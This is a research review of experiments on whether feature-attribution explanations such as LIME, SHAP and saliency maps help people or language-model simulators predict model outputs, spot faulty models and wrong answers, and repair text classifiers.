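| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |

The order is the same, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The agent saw the explanation of the input whose output it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately prevented. LIME fits its weights to the model's output around that input, so those weights can largely reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues present the human figures as forward simulation, but the figures match Hase and Bansal's results for tabular data pooled over both types of test. Three conditions would also fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

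A new experiment gives better support. In it, 80 crowdworkers predicted whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. They were right 49% of the time with no explanation, 41% with SHAP scores and 69% with LIME. The agents were right at least 93% of the time with LIME and at most 65% with everything else. LIME's weights approximate the local slope, which directly answers the question, whereas the impossibility theorems imply that a SHAP score needn't have the same sign as the slope. In a different task, detecting an error in the training data, SHAP helped people and LIME did not. Developers therefore have to choose a method for the particular question they have, because a good result on one question doesn't show that the method will work on another.

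Chen and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy. If an agent scores 100%, the explanation contains the answer, but people may still be unable to extract it.

### Predicting the answers of language models

These experiments used classifiers, but Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, tested explanations of two small generative models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-Alpaca and the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Their benchmark has yes-or-no questions on twelve safety-related topics, including harmful requests, sycophancy and power seeking. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a predictor can't succeed just by knowing the subject. Each question comes from a template with five slots, and some of the phrases that fill them appear only in the test set.

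GPT-4 played the part of the person. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions with the model's probability of answering yes. In the treatment conditions, it also saw an explanation of each of those ten answers. It then estimated the probability for the test question, which had no explanation. If the model's probability is $y$ and the estimate is $\tilde y$, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

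$$y\log\frac{y}{\tilde y}+(1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde y}.$$

With natural logarithms, estimating 60% when the model's probability is 80% gives an error of 0.09.

| Explanation | Mean error, Flan-Alpaca | Mean error, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |

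No method reliably beat the control. On sycophancy, where a developer might well want help, attention raised the error for Flan-Alpaca from 0.19 to 0.22, and integrated gradients left it unchanged.

Mills and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation. They replaced the language model with a simple formula that added up scores for the five slots. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when it received a rough description of which slots mattered and in what direction, and to 0.16 with the actual weights. The test can therefore detect useful information. But these explanations described the whole formula, like Arora and colleagues' list of cue words, and the starting error was much higher, leaving more room for improvement. GPT-4 also saw attention and integrated gradients only as a list of the 25 highest-scoring tokens. A list ranked by absolute size doesn't show whether a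 word pushed towards yes or no.

Ten human labellers, working 40 hours each, made the same kind of predictions about Flan-Alpaca on five topics. Overall, there was no clear difference between any explanation and the control in their results either. On hiring decisions, though, attribution and written reasons helped the labellers but showed no benefit for GPT-4.

A newer experiment seems more favourable. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. They showed GPT-5-mini a question and the model's answer, then asked it to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Adding an explanation that named the highest-scoring word changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 points, while quoting the highest-scoring sentence raised it by 10 to 17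 points.

Much of that gain may come from facts in the quoted sentence rather than from information about the model. In Hong and Roth's formal description, GPT-5-mini receives the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the questions and the first answer. If the passage was left out, a quoted sentence would supply facts needed to answer the second question. For example, the sentence quoted to explain why a model named Arthur Woolf as the patentee of an 1805 engine also mentions an invention of his from 1804. A randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy for Llama 3 by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the highest-scoring one, so the scores did help select useful sentences. But with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the highest-scoring sentence added only 3.9 points.

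The model's own step-by-step reasoning helped most, adding 18 to 24 points. When Hong and Roth used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain was still 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama 3 itself. Most of the benefit evidently came from information about the passage, which any reader could have used, rather than about Llama 3.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

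Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined this problem by repeating and extending ConSim, a 2025 protocol in which a language model acts as the simulator. The simulator receives 20 texts with a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's output on 20 more. Half of the classifier's predictions are wrong, as in Hase and Bansal's design. The original ConSim tested concept explanations, which describe a model's internal activity in terms such as "dentistry". Poché and colleagues added attribution scores and written rationales, and used six datasets and four simulators with at most 15 billion parameters each.

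For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally added one to three percentage points, and attributions and rationales added less or nothing. The gain from attributions was significant only for Qwen 3.5. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1, did significantly worse with attributions than without. Poché and colleagues also compared ten attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. LIME came first by 0.1 to 0.4 points, but none of the 45 pairwise differences between methods was significant.

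The researchers suspect that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, even with no examples. They matched the classifier's output only 45 to 53% of the time, about the same as if they had labelled every review correctly. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its scores.

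Balancing right and wrong predictions doesn't fully remove the shortcut. On several datasets, a simulator given only the task description and class names scored above 70%. Even if it matched every correct prediction, it must have matched more than 40% of the errors, since $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.4=0.7$. A simulator can therefore predict many of the classifier's errors without learning anything about the classifier, presumably because both models make the same mistakes on ambiguous texts.

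ConSim's remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another loophole by testing a useless explanation that only names the predicted class. It made almost no difference when the real names were visible, but with anonymous labels it beat every other concept method and scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation, because it revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon". Attribution scores could leak labels in the same way, for instance by highlighting "teeth" in a dentist's biography.

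### Are the explanations or the tests at fault?

Some of the weak results are due to the tests themselves. Hase and Bansal's confidence intervals are wide enough that a useful effect could have gone undetected. Arora and colleagues' participants couldn't predict even a linear model's outputs from its true weights, so their failure to predict BERT's outputs is weak evidence against LIME or integrated gradients. Poché and colleagues' simulators often didn't need an explanation to predict the model's outputs.

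Language-model judges are also a poor substitute for people, so a developer can't use their scores to estimate how much a person would learn from an explanation. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's written explanations improved the judges' predictions by between 15 and 32 percentage points on average across three explained models. People's predictions improved by 2 points, though they saw only a subset of the GPT-4 cases. The judges agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

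But even better tests probably wouldn't show that local attribution is a good general guide to a model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues' cue words and Mills and colleagues' formula show that people and software do respond to some explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise reports that language models' explanations of their own answers raised predictor models' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Attribution scores are more fundamentally limited because they describe one output on one input, while simulation tests measure how well they help predict outputs on other inputs. A person can generalise from many sets of highlights only if the same features recur with similar effects, which is more likely in a table of incomes than in a conversation with a chatbot.

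### From predicting behaviour to fixing it

Developers seldom need to predict an output they can get by running the model. Prediction matters more for inputs nobody has thought to try, such as those the model might handle badly under a new system prompt. Even then, accurate prediction doesn't require knowing the cause. A developer who has seen a chatbot give in to several confident users can expect it to give in to the next one, without knowing what in the prompt or training data causes this.

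Someone can also know how to change an output without being able to predict it. With the list of cue words, Arora and colleagues' participants flipped 32% of BERT's verdicts in the test phase, compared with 12% in the control group. They predicted 56% of the verdicts correctly, compared with 57% in the control group. Measuring only prediction would not have shown the list's clearest benefit.

Editing a review to flip the classifier's verdict is closer to debugging, but it differs from fixing a fault. Participants got credit even for turning a correct verdict into a wrong one, and they changed the review rather than the classifier. The task most resembles the work of developers who write prompts, because they can often fix a problem by editing the input. The most relevant result for them is the 8.8-point gain from integrated gradients while the highlights were on screen, but that experiment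 used a BERT classifier and hotel reviews, not long prompts to a generative model.

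## Experiments on finding a bug or a wrong answer

Developers have to judge whether something is wrong with a model, which participants in simulation experiments don't have to do. Before a release, developers decide whether the whole model is fit for use, and afterwards they judge individual outputs. Researchers have tested whether attribution scores help with either task, usually with students or crowdworkers instead of developers, and often using images instead of text.

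### Dog classifiers for sale

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built image classifiers with known defects and asked people whether a company should sell them. They sorted bugs by source. The training data can have wrong labels or backgrounds that give away the class, a coding mistake can erase the model's learned weights, and the input can be of a kind absent from the training data.

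The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers and saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and attribution maps computed with gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

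Three of the four bugs (random training labels, a reset final layer, and photographs of breeds the model had never learned) produced visibly wrong breed names. Participants rejected these models and nearly always gave the wrong predictions, not the maps, as their reason. For the fourth bug, each breed had its own background in the training photographs, such as canyons for beagles and highways for pugs, and the test photographs kept the same pairings. This model could name the dogs correctly from the background, so its predictions would not reveal the bug. The table shows the mean ratings.

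| Map shown | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using attributions. That seems slightly too strong for gradients and SmoothGrad, whose users rated the faulty model more than 1.5 points lower than the sound one. Most participants also noted that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected. But everyone in the study saw maps, so we don't know how participants would have rated the model if they had seen only the images, such as pugs on highways. With integrated gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one.

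The researchers also tested, without human participants, whether maps could expose a mislabelled training image. They compared maps of the image from two models, one trained with the correct label and one with the wrong label. The maps were nearly alike, with structural similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. Training-data attribution looked more promising for this bug. In a test on 50 mislabelled examples, a developer would have had to check about 11% of the training set on average to find each one.

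### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added a spurious cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

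They then compared attribution maps in three ways, again by structural similarity.

- **Known cue.** How closely does the faulty model's map of an image with the cue match an ideal map that puts all the score on the cue? A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern.** How similar are the faulty and sound models' maps of an image without the cue? A high value is bad, because a user who has only ordinary images would notice nothing.
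- **False alarm.** How similar are the two models' maps of an image with the cue? A high value is bad, because the sound model would look guilty too. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal map.

The table compares the known-cue results for the hospital tag with the results for that variant. Each cell shows the match with the ideal map, first for the faulty model and then for the sound one.

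| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they highlight it almost as strongly when the model doesn't. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the sound model's maps matched the ideal map slightly better than the faulty model's did. The measure may explain part of this, because the ideal map is blank almost everywhere and any mostly blank map will resemble it. Even so, a developer who suspects the tag and sees it highlighted has learned little. Erasing the tag and running the model again would show whether the model relies on it. No method worked reliably for the blurred background,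 even when the cue was known.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. For every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity for the tag was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or nearly weak on the paper's scale. Taken literally, this means the maps did change, which should count in the methods' favour. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue, and they are probably right for a simpler reason, which is that a map can only score what is in the image, and the tag isn't there. A developer also has no sound copy of the model to compare with, and two separately trained models can have different maps even if neither is faulty.

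The 2022 study also included the control that the 2020 one lacked. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only the predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, a list of influential training images, or results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept named by the user, such as stripes, affects a class. The table gives the median ratings.

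| Shown | Sound, uninformed | Sound, informed | Faulty, uninformed | Faulty, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who used TCAV and had been told about the cue rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad users gave it a median rating of 3, one point lower than people who saw only predictions, so the maps may have made them hesitate. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team of undecided testers might well release the model. Telling SmoothGrad users about the cue did not lower their median rating.

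Some of this should be easier with text, because a reader can judge the meaning of a highlighted word, while a bright patch on an X-ray might mark the tag or the bone beside it. Other difficulties apply to text too. Scores can't highlight a trigger phrase that isn't in the prompt, and a shortcut that doesn't depend on any single word is hard to spot, like a blurred background in an image.

### A placebo for explanations

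In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) had 796 crowdworkers compare pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the second was less accurate in New York. Participants saw a bar chart of feature scores for each model and chose the model they expected to be more accurate in real use. One group saw random scores, as a check on whether explanations help for reasons unrelated to their content.

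Some groups saw SHAP scores. Others saw the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, which are linear models that many researchers consider interpretable without further explanation. The placebo group saw bars of random length. In the "sparse" version of the data, the models used eight more features, mostly yes-or-no categories. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Scores shown | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
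|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

The placebo group, which saw random bars, was still right 60% of the time on sparse data. Dinu and colleagues plausibly suggest that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing, since the screen also showed each model's error. The instructions told people not to do this, but always doing so would have been right in 5 of 10 dense cases and 6 of 10 sparse ones, which matches the placebo results almost exactly.

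SHAP's 69.5% was 9 points above the placebo and nearly 20 above chance. It was the best result for any explanation in the experiment, and the fault, a model trained on data from the wrong place, was realistic. But the effect depended heavily on the dataset. On dense data, SHAP's lead over the placebo was only 3 points, and on sparse data, ridge weights did worse than random bars. The participants were also novices, and feature scores may be easier to use on tables than on text.

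### Accepting or rejecting a single output

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied single predictions rather than whole models in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Everyone first saw a short definition of the label and three example images. The 320 lay participants worked with either ImageNet, which covers a thousand everyday categories, or a set of 120 dog breeds. At least 30 people saw each display.

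Two displays showed attribution maps, one from GradCAM and one from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small regions that best preserve the prediction. The researchers also tried gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to use. A third display showed a heat map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier, so it served as a placebo. The last display showed the three training images with the predicted label that were most similar to the input. The table gives participants' average accuracy.

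| Shown with the confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object (placebo) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, neither attribution method differed significantly from the placebo. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the training images than with the confidence score alone. The maps usually covered the dog's body without showing which feature distinguished the breed, so they gave non-experts no reason to doubt the label.

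These averages come from a deliberately difficult set of images. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the image to fool the classifier, so someone who rejected every label would have been right 67% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs with a natural mix of right and wrong labels, most of them right. For everyday objects, the estimates were 80.8% for the classifier with an automatic confidence cut-off, 84.8% for people who saw the confidence score, and up to 88.8% for people who also saw a heat map. Heat maps do seem to help here, but the placebo also beat the automatic cut-off by at least about 6 points, so at least part of the gain came from something other than information about the classifier.

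The researchers repeated the task on everyday objects with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The five who used GradCAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar training images. These groups are tiny. No expert worked without an explanation, so the result compares the two tools but doesn't show whether either one helped.

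The study also compared participants' accuracy with three standard automatic measures that researchers use in place of people. These measures test plausibility by checking whether a heat map falls on the object a person has outlined. Their correlation with participants' accuracy was between −0.12 and 0.07 in most cases, and 0.22 at best.

### Highlighted reviews and quoted evidence

Some earlier studies of text had been more encouraging, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues found a common weakness in them in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In eight studies they reviewed, people did better with explained recommendations from an AI than alone, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is this accurate, any display that makes people defer to it will raise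 their score, even if it doesn't help them recognise when the AI is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants either judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews with influential words highlighted, or answered law-school admission questions with written explanations. In every condition, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. But explanations did not raise accuracy significantly more than showing only the AI's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

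A pilot with beer reviews suggests that unfaithful scores were not the main problem. The classifier was a logistic regression, and the highlights showed its actual word weights. People who saw the highlights still accepted more wrong recommendations than people who saw only the classifier's confidence. The effect was weaker when the highlights also marked words for the opposite sentiment in a second colour. With one colour, a reader could stop at a highlighted cheerful opening and miss the complaint at the end. But overall accuracy did not improve with two-colour highlights, or with an adaptive version that explained the opposite sentiment only when the AI was unsure.

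Quoting evidence for an answer has helped people judge it more than highlighting the input that influenced it. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, tested a system that answers factual questions from Wikipedia. In each of seven conditions, 75 crowdworkers accepted or rejected 40 of its answers, half of them wrong. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 for accepting a wrong one. When the system spoke its answers, adding a sentence or passage of evidence helped people more than stating a calibrated confidence. A single sentence was the best spoken explanation, but a whole paragraph worked better on screen.

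These explanations quoted the text in which the system found its answer, so the reader could check whether the passage supported it. They were not attribution scores. The experiment had no group that saw answers on screen without evidence, and the researchers had left out questions where the answer was right but the passage failed to justify it. Even under these favourable conditions, the evidence often persuaded people to accept wrong answers. *QED* (2020) introduced a related framework that linked phrases in the question to phrases in a supporting sentence. It tested these links with raters, using hand-made annotations instead of a model's output, and González and colleagues describe the resulting improvement as marginal.

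### Answers that a language model highlights itself

Newer experiments highlight parts of answers from large language models. In the two most relevant experiments, the highlights did not come from an attribution method, though they might look the same to a user.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to repeat a question with tags around its key facts, then answer step by step, tagging the places that used those facts. The interface showed matching tags in the same colour. The model writes these tags as part of its output, so they show what it presents as important, which may differ from what influenced the answer.

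The researchers had 63 students check answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Both groups of students saw the same answers, but only one group saw the colours.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

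Highlights made checking about a quarter faster, but people accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. They also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between the acceptance rates for the two narrowed from 51 points to 39. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points, so the rise of about 5 points in right answers accepted could easily be chance, while the 17-point rise in wrong answers accepted is less likely to be.

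The researchers argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. If the model is right with probability $p$, the figures in the table imply that highlights help overall only when

$$5.7\,p>17.4\,(1-p),$$

which means $p>0.75$. An ordinary user of a good model is probably above that threshold. A developer going through complaints or failed tests is looking at a collection of outputs with far more errors, and there the same highlights would do harm.

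*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Written explanations with supporting details also made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. So did explanations that contradicted themselves, presumably because the contradictions gave readers a reason to doubt the answer.

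### Marking suspected errors

A display can supply that reason for doubt directly. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to detect errors in answers and highlighted the sentences it flagged. Its labels distinguished sentences that contradicted the source documents from sentences that the documents didn't support. The answers concerned fictional company documents, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and 63 of the 100 answers contained at least one planted error.

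Twelve annotators each worked through 20 answers with each of four displays, for 960 trials in all. They could open the source documents and had five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions about what the documents said.

| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.781 |
| Suspected errors in one colour | 0.844 |
| A colour for each type of error | 0.875 |
| Two colours and a written reason | 0.869 |

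Annotators performed clearly better with each of the three kinds of highlighting than with the plain answer. The differences among the three were too small to rank them, and adding written reasons to two colours brought no measured gain. Annotators still ranked displays with more information as more useful. High ratings without better performance also appeared in the simulation tests. Annotators opened the source documents about 12 times per 20 answers with two colours, but 9 times when they also had written reasons. The evidence for this difference is weak, but some annotators may have relied on the written reason instead of checking the source.

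The marks helped partly because they were accurate. GPT-5 labelled 96.5% of the sentences correctly, but in material it had also written, and errors that arise naturally are probably harder to detect. In a final round, Kamei and colleagues swapped the labels on half of a new set of answers. Participants' accuracy was 0.900 on answers with unaltered labels and 0.786 on those with swapped labels. The lower figure is about the same as with no highlights in the main experiment. The size of the drop is uncertain because the round came last and the two halves contained different questions. Still, people evidently follow error marks too, so the marks need to come from a good detector.

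The contrast with HoT suggests that what a highlight means matters more than how it looks. If a number strongly influences an answer, attribution scores will highlight it whether or not the model read it correctly. A reader who sees the answer tied to words in the question may take the link as support and stop checking, whereas a mark that means "this may be wrong" sends the reader to the source. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. People in the HoT experiment judged the answer, while Kamei and colleagues tested what people had learned and let them consult the documents. Neither experiment compared both kinds of highlight on the same answers or used real attribution scores.

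Error detectors and attribution scores could help with different parts of debugging. An error detector can help a developer notice that a sentence in a summary is false, but it doesn't show which part of a 50-page prompt led the model to write it. Attribution scores for that sentence might. Since the developer already knows the sentence is false, the highlights are no longer a reason to accept it, but the developer could still accept the highlighted passage as the cause without testing it. An experiment could measure both the benefit and this risk by giving every developer the flagged sentence, giving only half of them the scores, and counting how many in each group find the passage whose removal corrects the output.

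## Experiments on repairing classifiers through explanations

Once a developer knows which words caused a model's errors, the obvious repair is to make the model ignore them. Researchers have tried this in a repeated loop, mostly with text classifiers. The system shows a person the words that contributed most to the model's predictions. The person marks the ones that shouldn't count, the system updates the model, and the researchers test it again. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 such studies published from 2009 onwards.

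Thirteen of the 15 studies repaired classifiers that read a single text. Most showed people input attributions, while others showed influential training examples. Recruited people gave the feedback in ten studies, and software generated it in four.

How researchers apply a person's correction depends on the model. A naive Bayes classifier has a separate weight for each word, so the system can change that weight directly. One study raised a word's weight by 20% for the class a person said it supported and cut it by 20% for the other class. A neural network has no single weight for a word, so researchers edit the training data, for instance by deleting the word, or change the training to discourage reliance on the word.

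Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also collected findings on human feedback. Lay people are poor at adjusting how much weight a word should get. They tend to correct the few words whose weights differ most from what they expect and ignore the rest. Corrections to individual predictions can together make the model worse overall, and feedback helps only a little when the model is already fairly good.

### Deleting words from a newsgroup classifier

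Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, tested repair through explanations on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model, and its only input was which words a post contained. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, partly because of shortcuts. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of 1,638 web pages, split evenly between the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%.

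Crowdworkers who were not experts in machine learning and didn't know about the web pages gave the feedback. Each saw ten posts, with LIME's ten top words for each, and marked words to delete. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten workers produced ten classifiers, five new workers repeated the process for each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250. A chain of three workers took under 11 minutes and removed about 200 words.

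Accuracy on the web pages rose after every round, though the later figures appear only in a graph. For comparison, a version the researchers cleaned by hand scored 69.0% on the web pages and 88.6% on the newsgroup posts. A developer who looked only at the newsgroup score would have thought the cleaning had damaged the model.

Workers improved the classifier more when the system picked posts whose explanations covered many different important words than when it picked posts at random. But both groups saw LIME scores, and no group deleted words without them. Anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and counting how often each word appears under each label would have exposed both "Posting" and the planted #0.

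Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite the objection that simple text processing could remove many of the bugs in these studies. A later experiment on the same task supports this objection. Researchers stripped headers and footers from the posts before training a small neural network. Before any feedback, the network already had a macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, of 0.731 on the web pages. The two models differ in other ways, so preprocessing may explain only part of the improvement.

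### Switching off hidden features

That network comes from *FIND*, by Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), who asked people to correct the model's internal features instead of individual words. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, which detect short phrases. Each summarised a text as 30 numbers, called features, and a final layer used them to choose a class. For every feature, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the training phrases that activated it most, and displayed these phrases as a word cloud.

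Ten crowdworkers looked at each cloud and said which class it fitted, if any. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used the feature, the researchers switched it off. In symbols, the final layer became

$$\mathbf p=\text{softmax}\big((W\odot Q)\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b\big),$$

where $\mathbf f$ holds the 30 features, $W$ and $\mathbf b$ are the layer's weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $Q$ starts with every entry equal to 1, and switching off a feature sets its column to 0. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the original data.

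The table shows the results of the crowdworkers' feedback, averaged over three networks per task. The gender gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the overall error rate and the error rates for texts about men and about women, so lower is better.

| Task | Features switched off | Macro F1 on the original kind of text | Test of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity or atheism | 14.3 | 0.853 → 0.828 | Macro F1 on web pages: 0.731 → 0.799 |
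| Sentiment of clothing reviews | 6 | 0.862 → 0.856 | Macro F1 on music reviews: 0.695 → 0.701 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | 11.3 | 0.950 → 0.934 | Gender gap in false negatives: 0.338 → 0.149 |
| Abusive or harmless text | 12 | 0.783 → 0.770 | Gender gap in false positives: 0.232 → 0.303 |

The repair worked well on the newsgroup classifier, which had learned to associate names such as Keith and Schneider with atheism. It helped little on the clothing reviews, which had no such obvious shortcut.

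The feedback made the abusive language classifier more biased. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the crowdworkers left these on because they indicated abuse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to switch off every feature whose main phrases mentioned gender. This lowered the gap to 0.205 but switched off 18 of the 30 features and reduced macro F1 to 0.743. A correct explanation can therefore lead to a bad repair if the same feature detects both what the classifier should use and what it should ignore.

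*FIND* also checks whether the explanations were informative. The researchers trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, had people rate the word clouds, and switched off features in groups of ten. In the convolutional network, removing the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while removing the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743. Ratings of uninformative clouds should not have produced this order. With an LSTM, however, removing the ten best-rated features barely changed the score (0.799 to 0.798), while removing the ten worst-rated lowered it to 0.793. The clouds evidently described the convolutional network much better than the LSTM.

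Current language models are probably closer to the LSTM in this respect, because their hidden features can combine information from a whole text. They also have far more features, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues considered even the 768 in the smaller version of BERT a heavy burden for human reviewers.

### Training against the marked words

A developer can also keep every word and feature but penalise the model for relying on the wrong ones. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

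$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

The first term rewards right answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The middle term is new. A person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if feature $d$ should not matter in example $n$, and training then pushes the gradient for that feature towards zero. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties.

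Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny images that it could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. Penalising attribution to the corners made the network switch to the other rule, and marking the corners as irrelevant in 50 images (0.2% of the data) was enough if every training batch included marked images. In another test, they added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. The square's shade matched the digit in training but was random in testing, and test accuracy fell from 96% to 55%. They report that the penalty overcame this shortcut too.

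The method has the same limitations as gradients. In the film crew's message, the gradient for "shoot" is already zero, so marking the word as irrelevant changes nothing. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be too small to be informative far from the boundary between classes.

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) turned the approach into a tool with a web interface. A user sees highlighted training texts, or a ranked list of words for the whole task, and clicks on a word to add or remove emphasis. The system then retrains the model to move its attribution scores towards 1 for words where the user added emphasis and towards 0 where the user removed it. When users review single texts, XMD shows only those that the model classified correctly, so this view can expose right answers given for bad reasons but cannot explain wrong answers.

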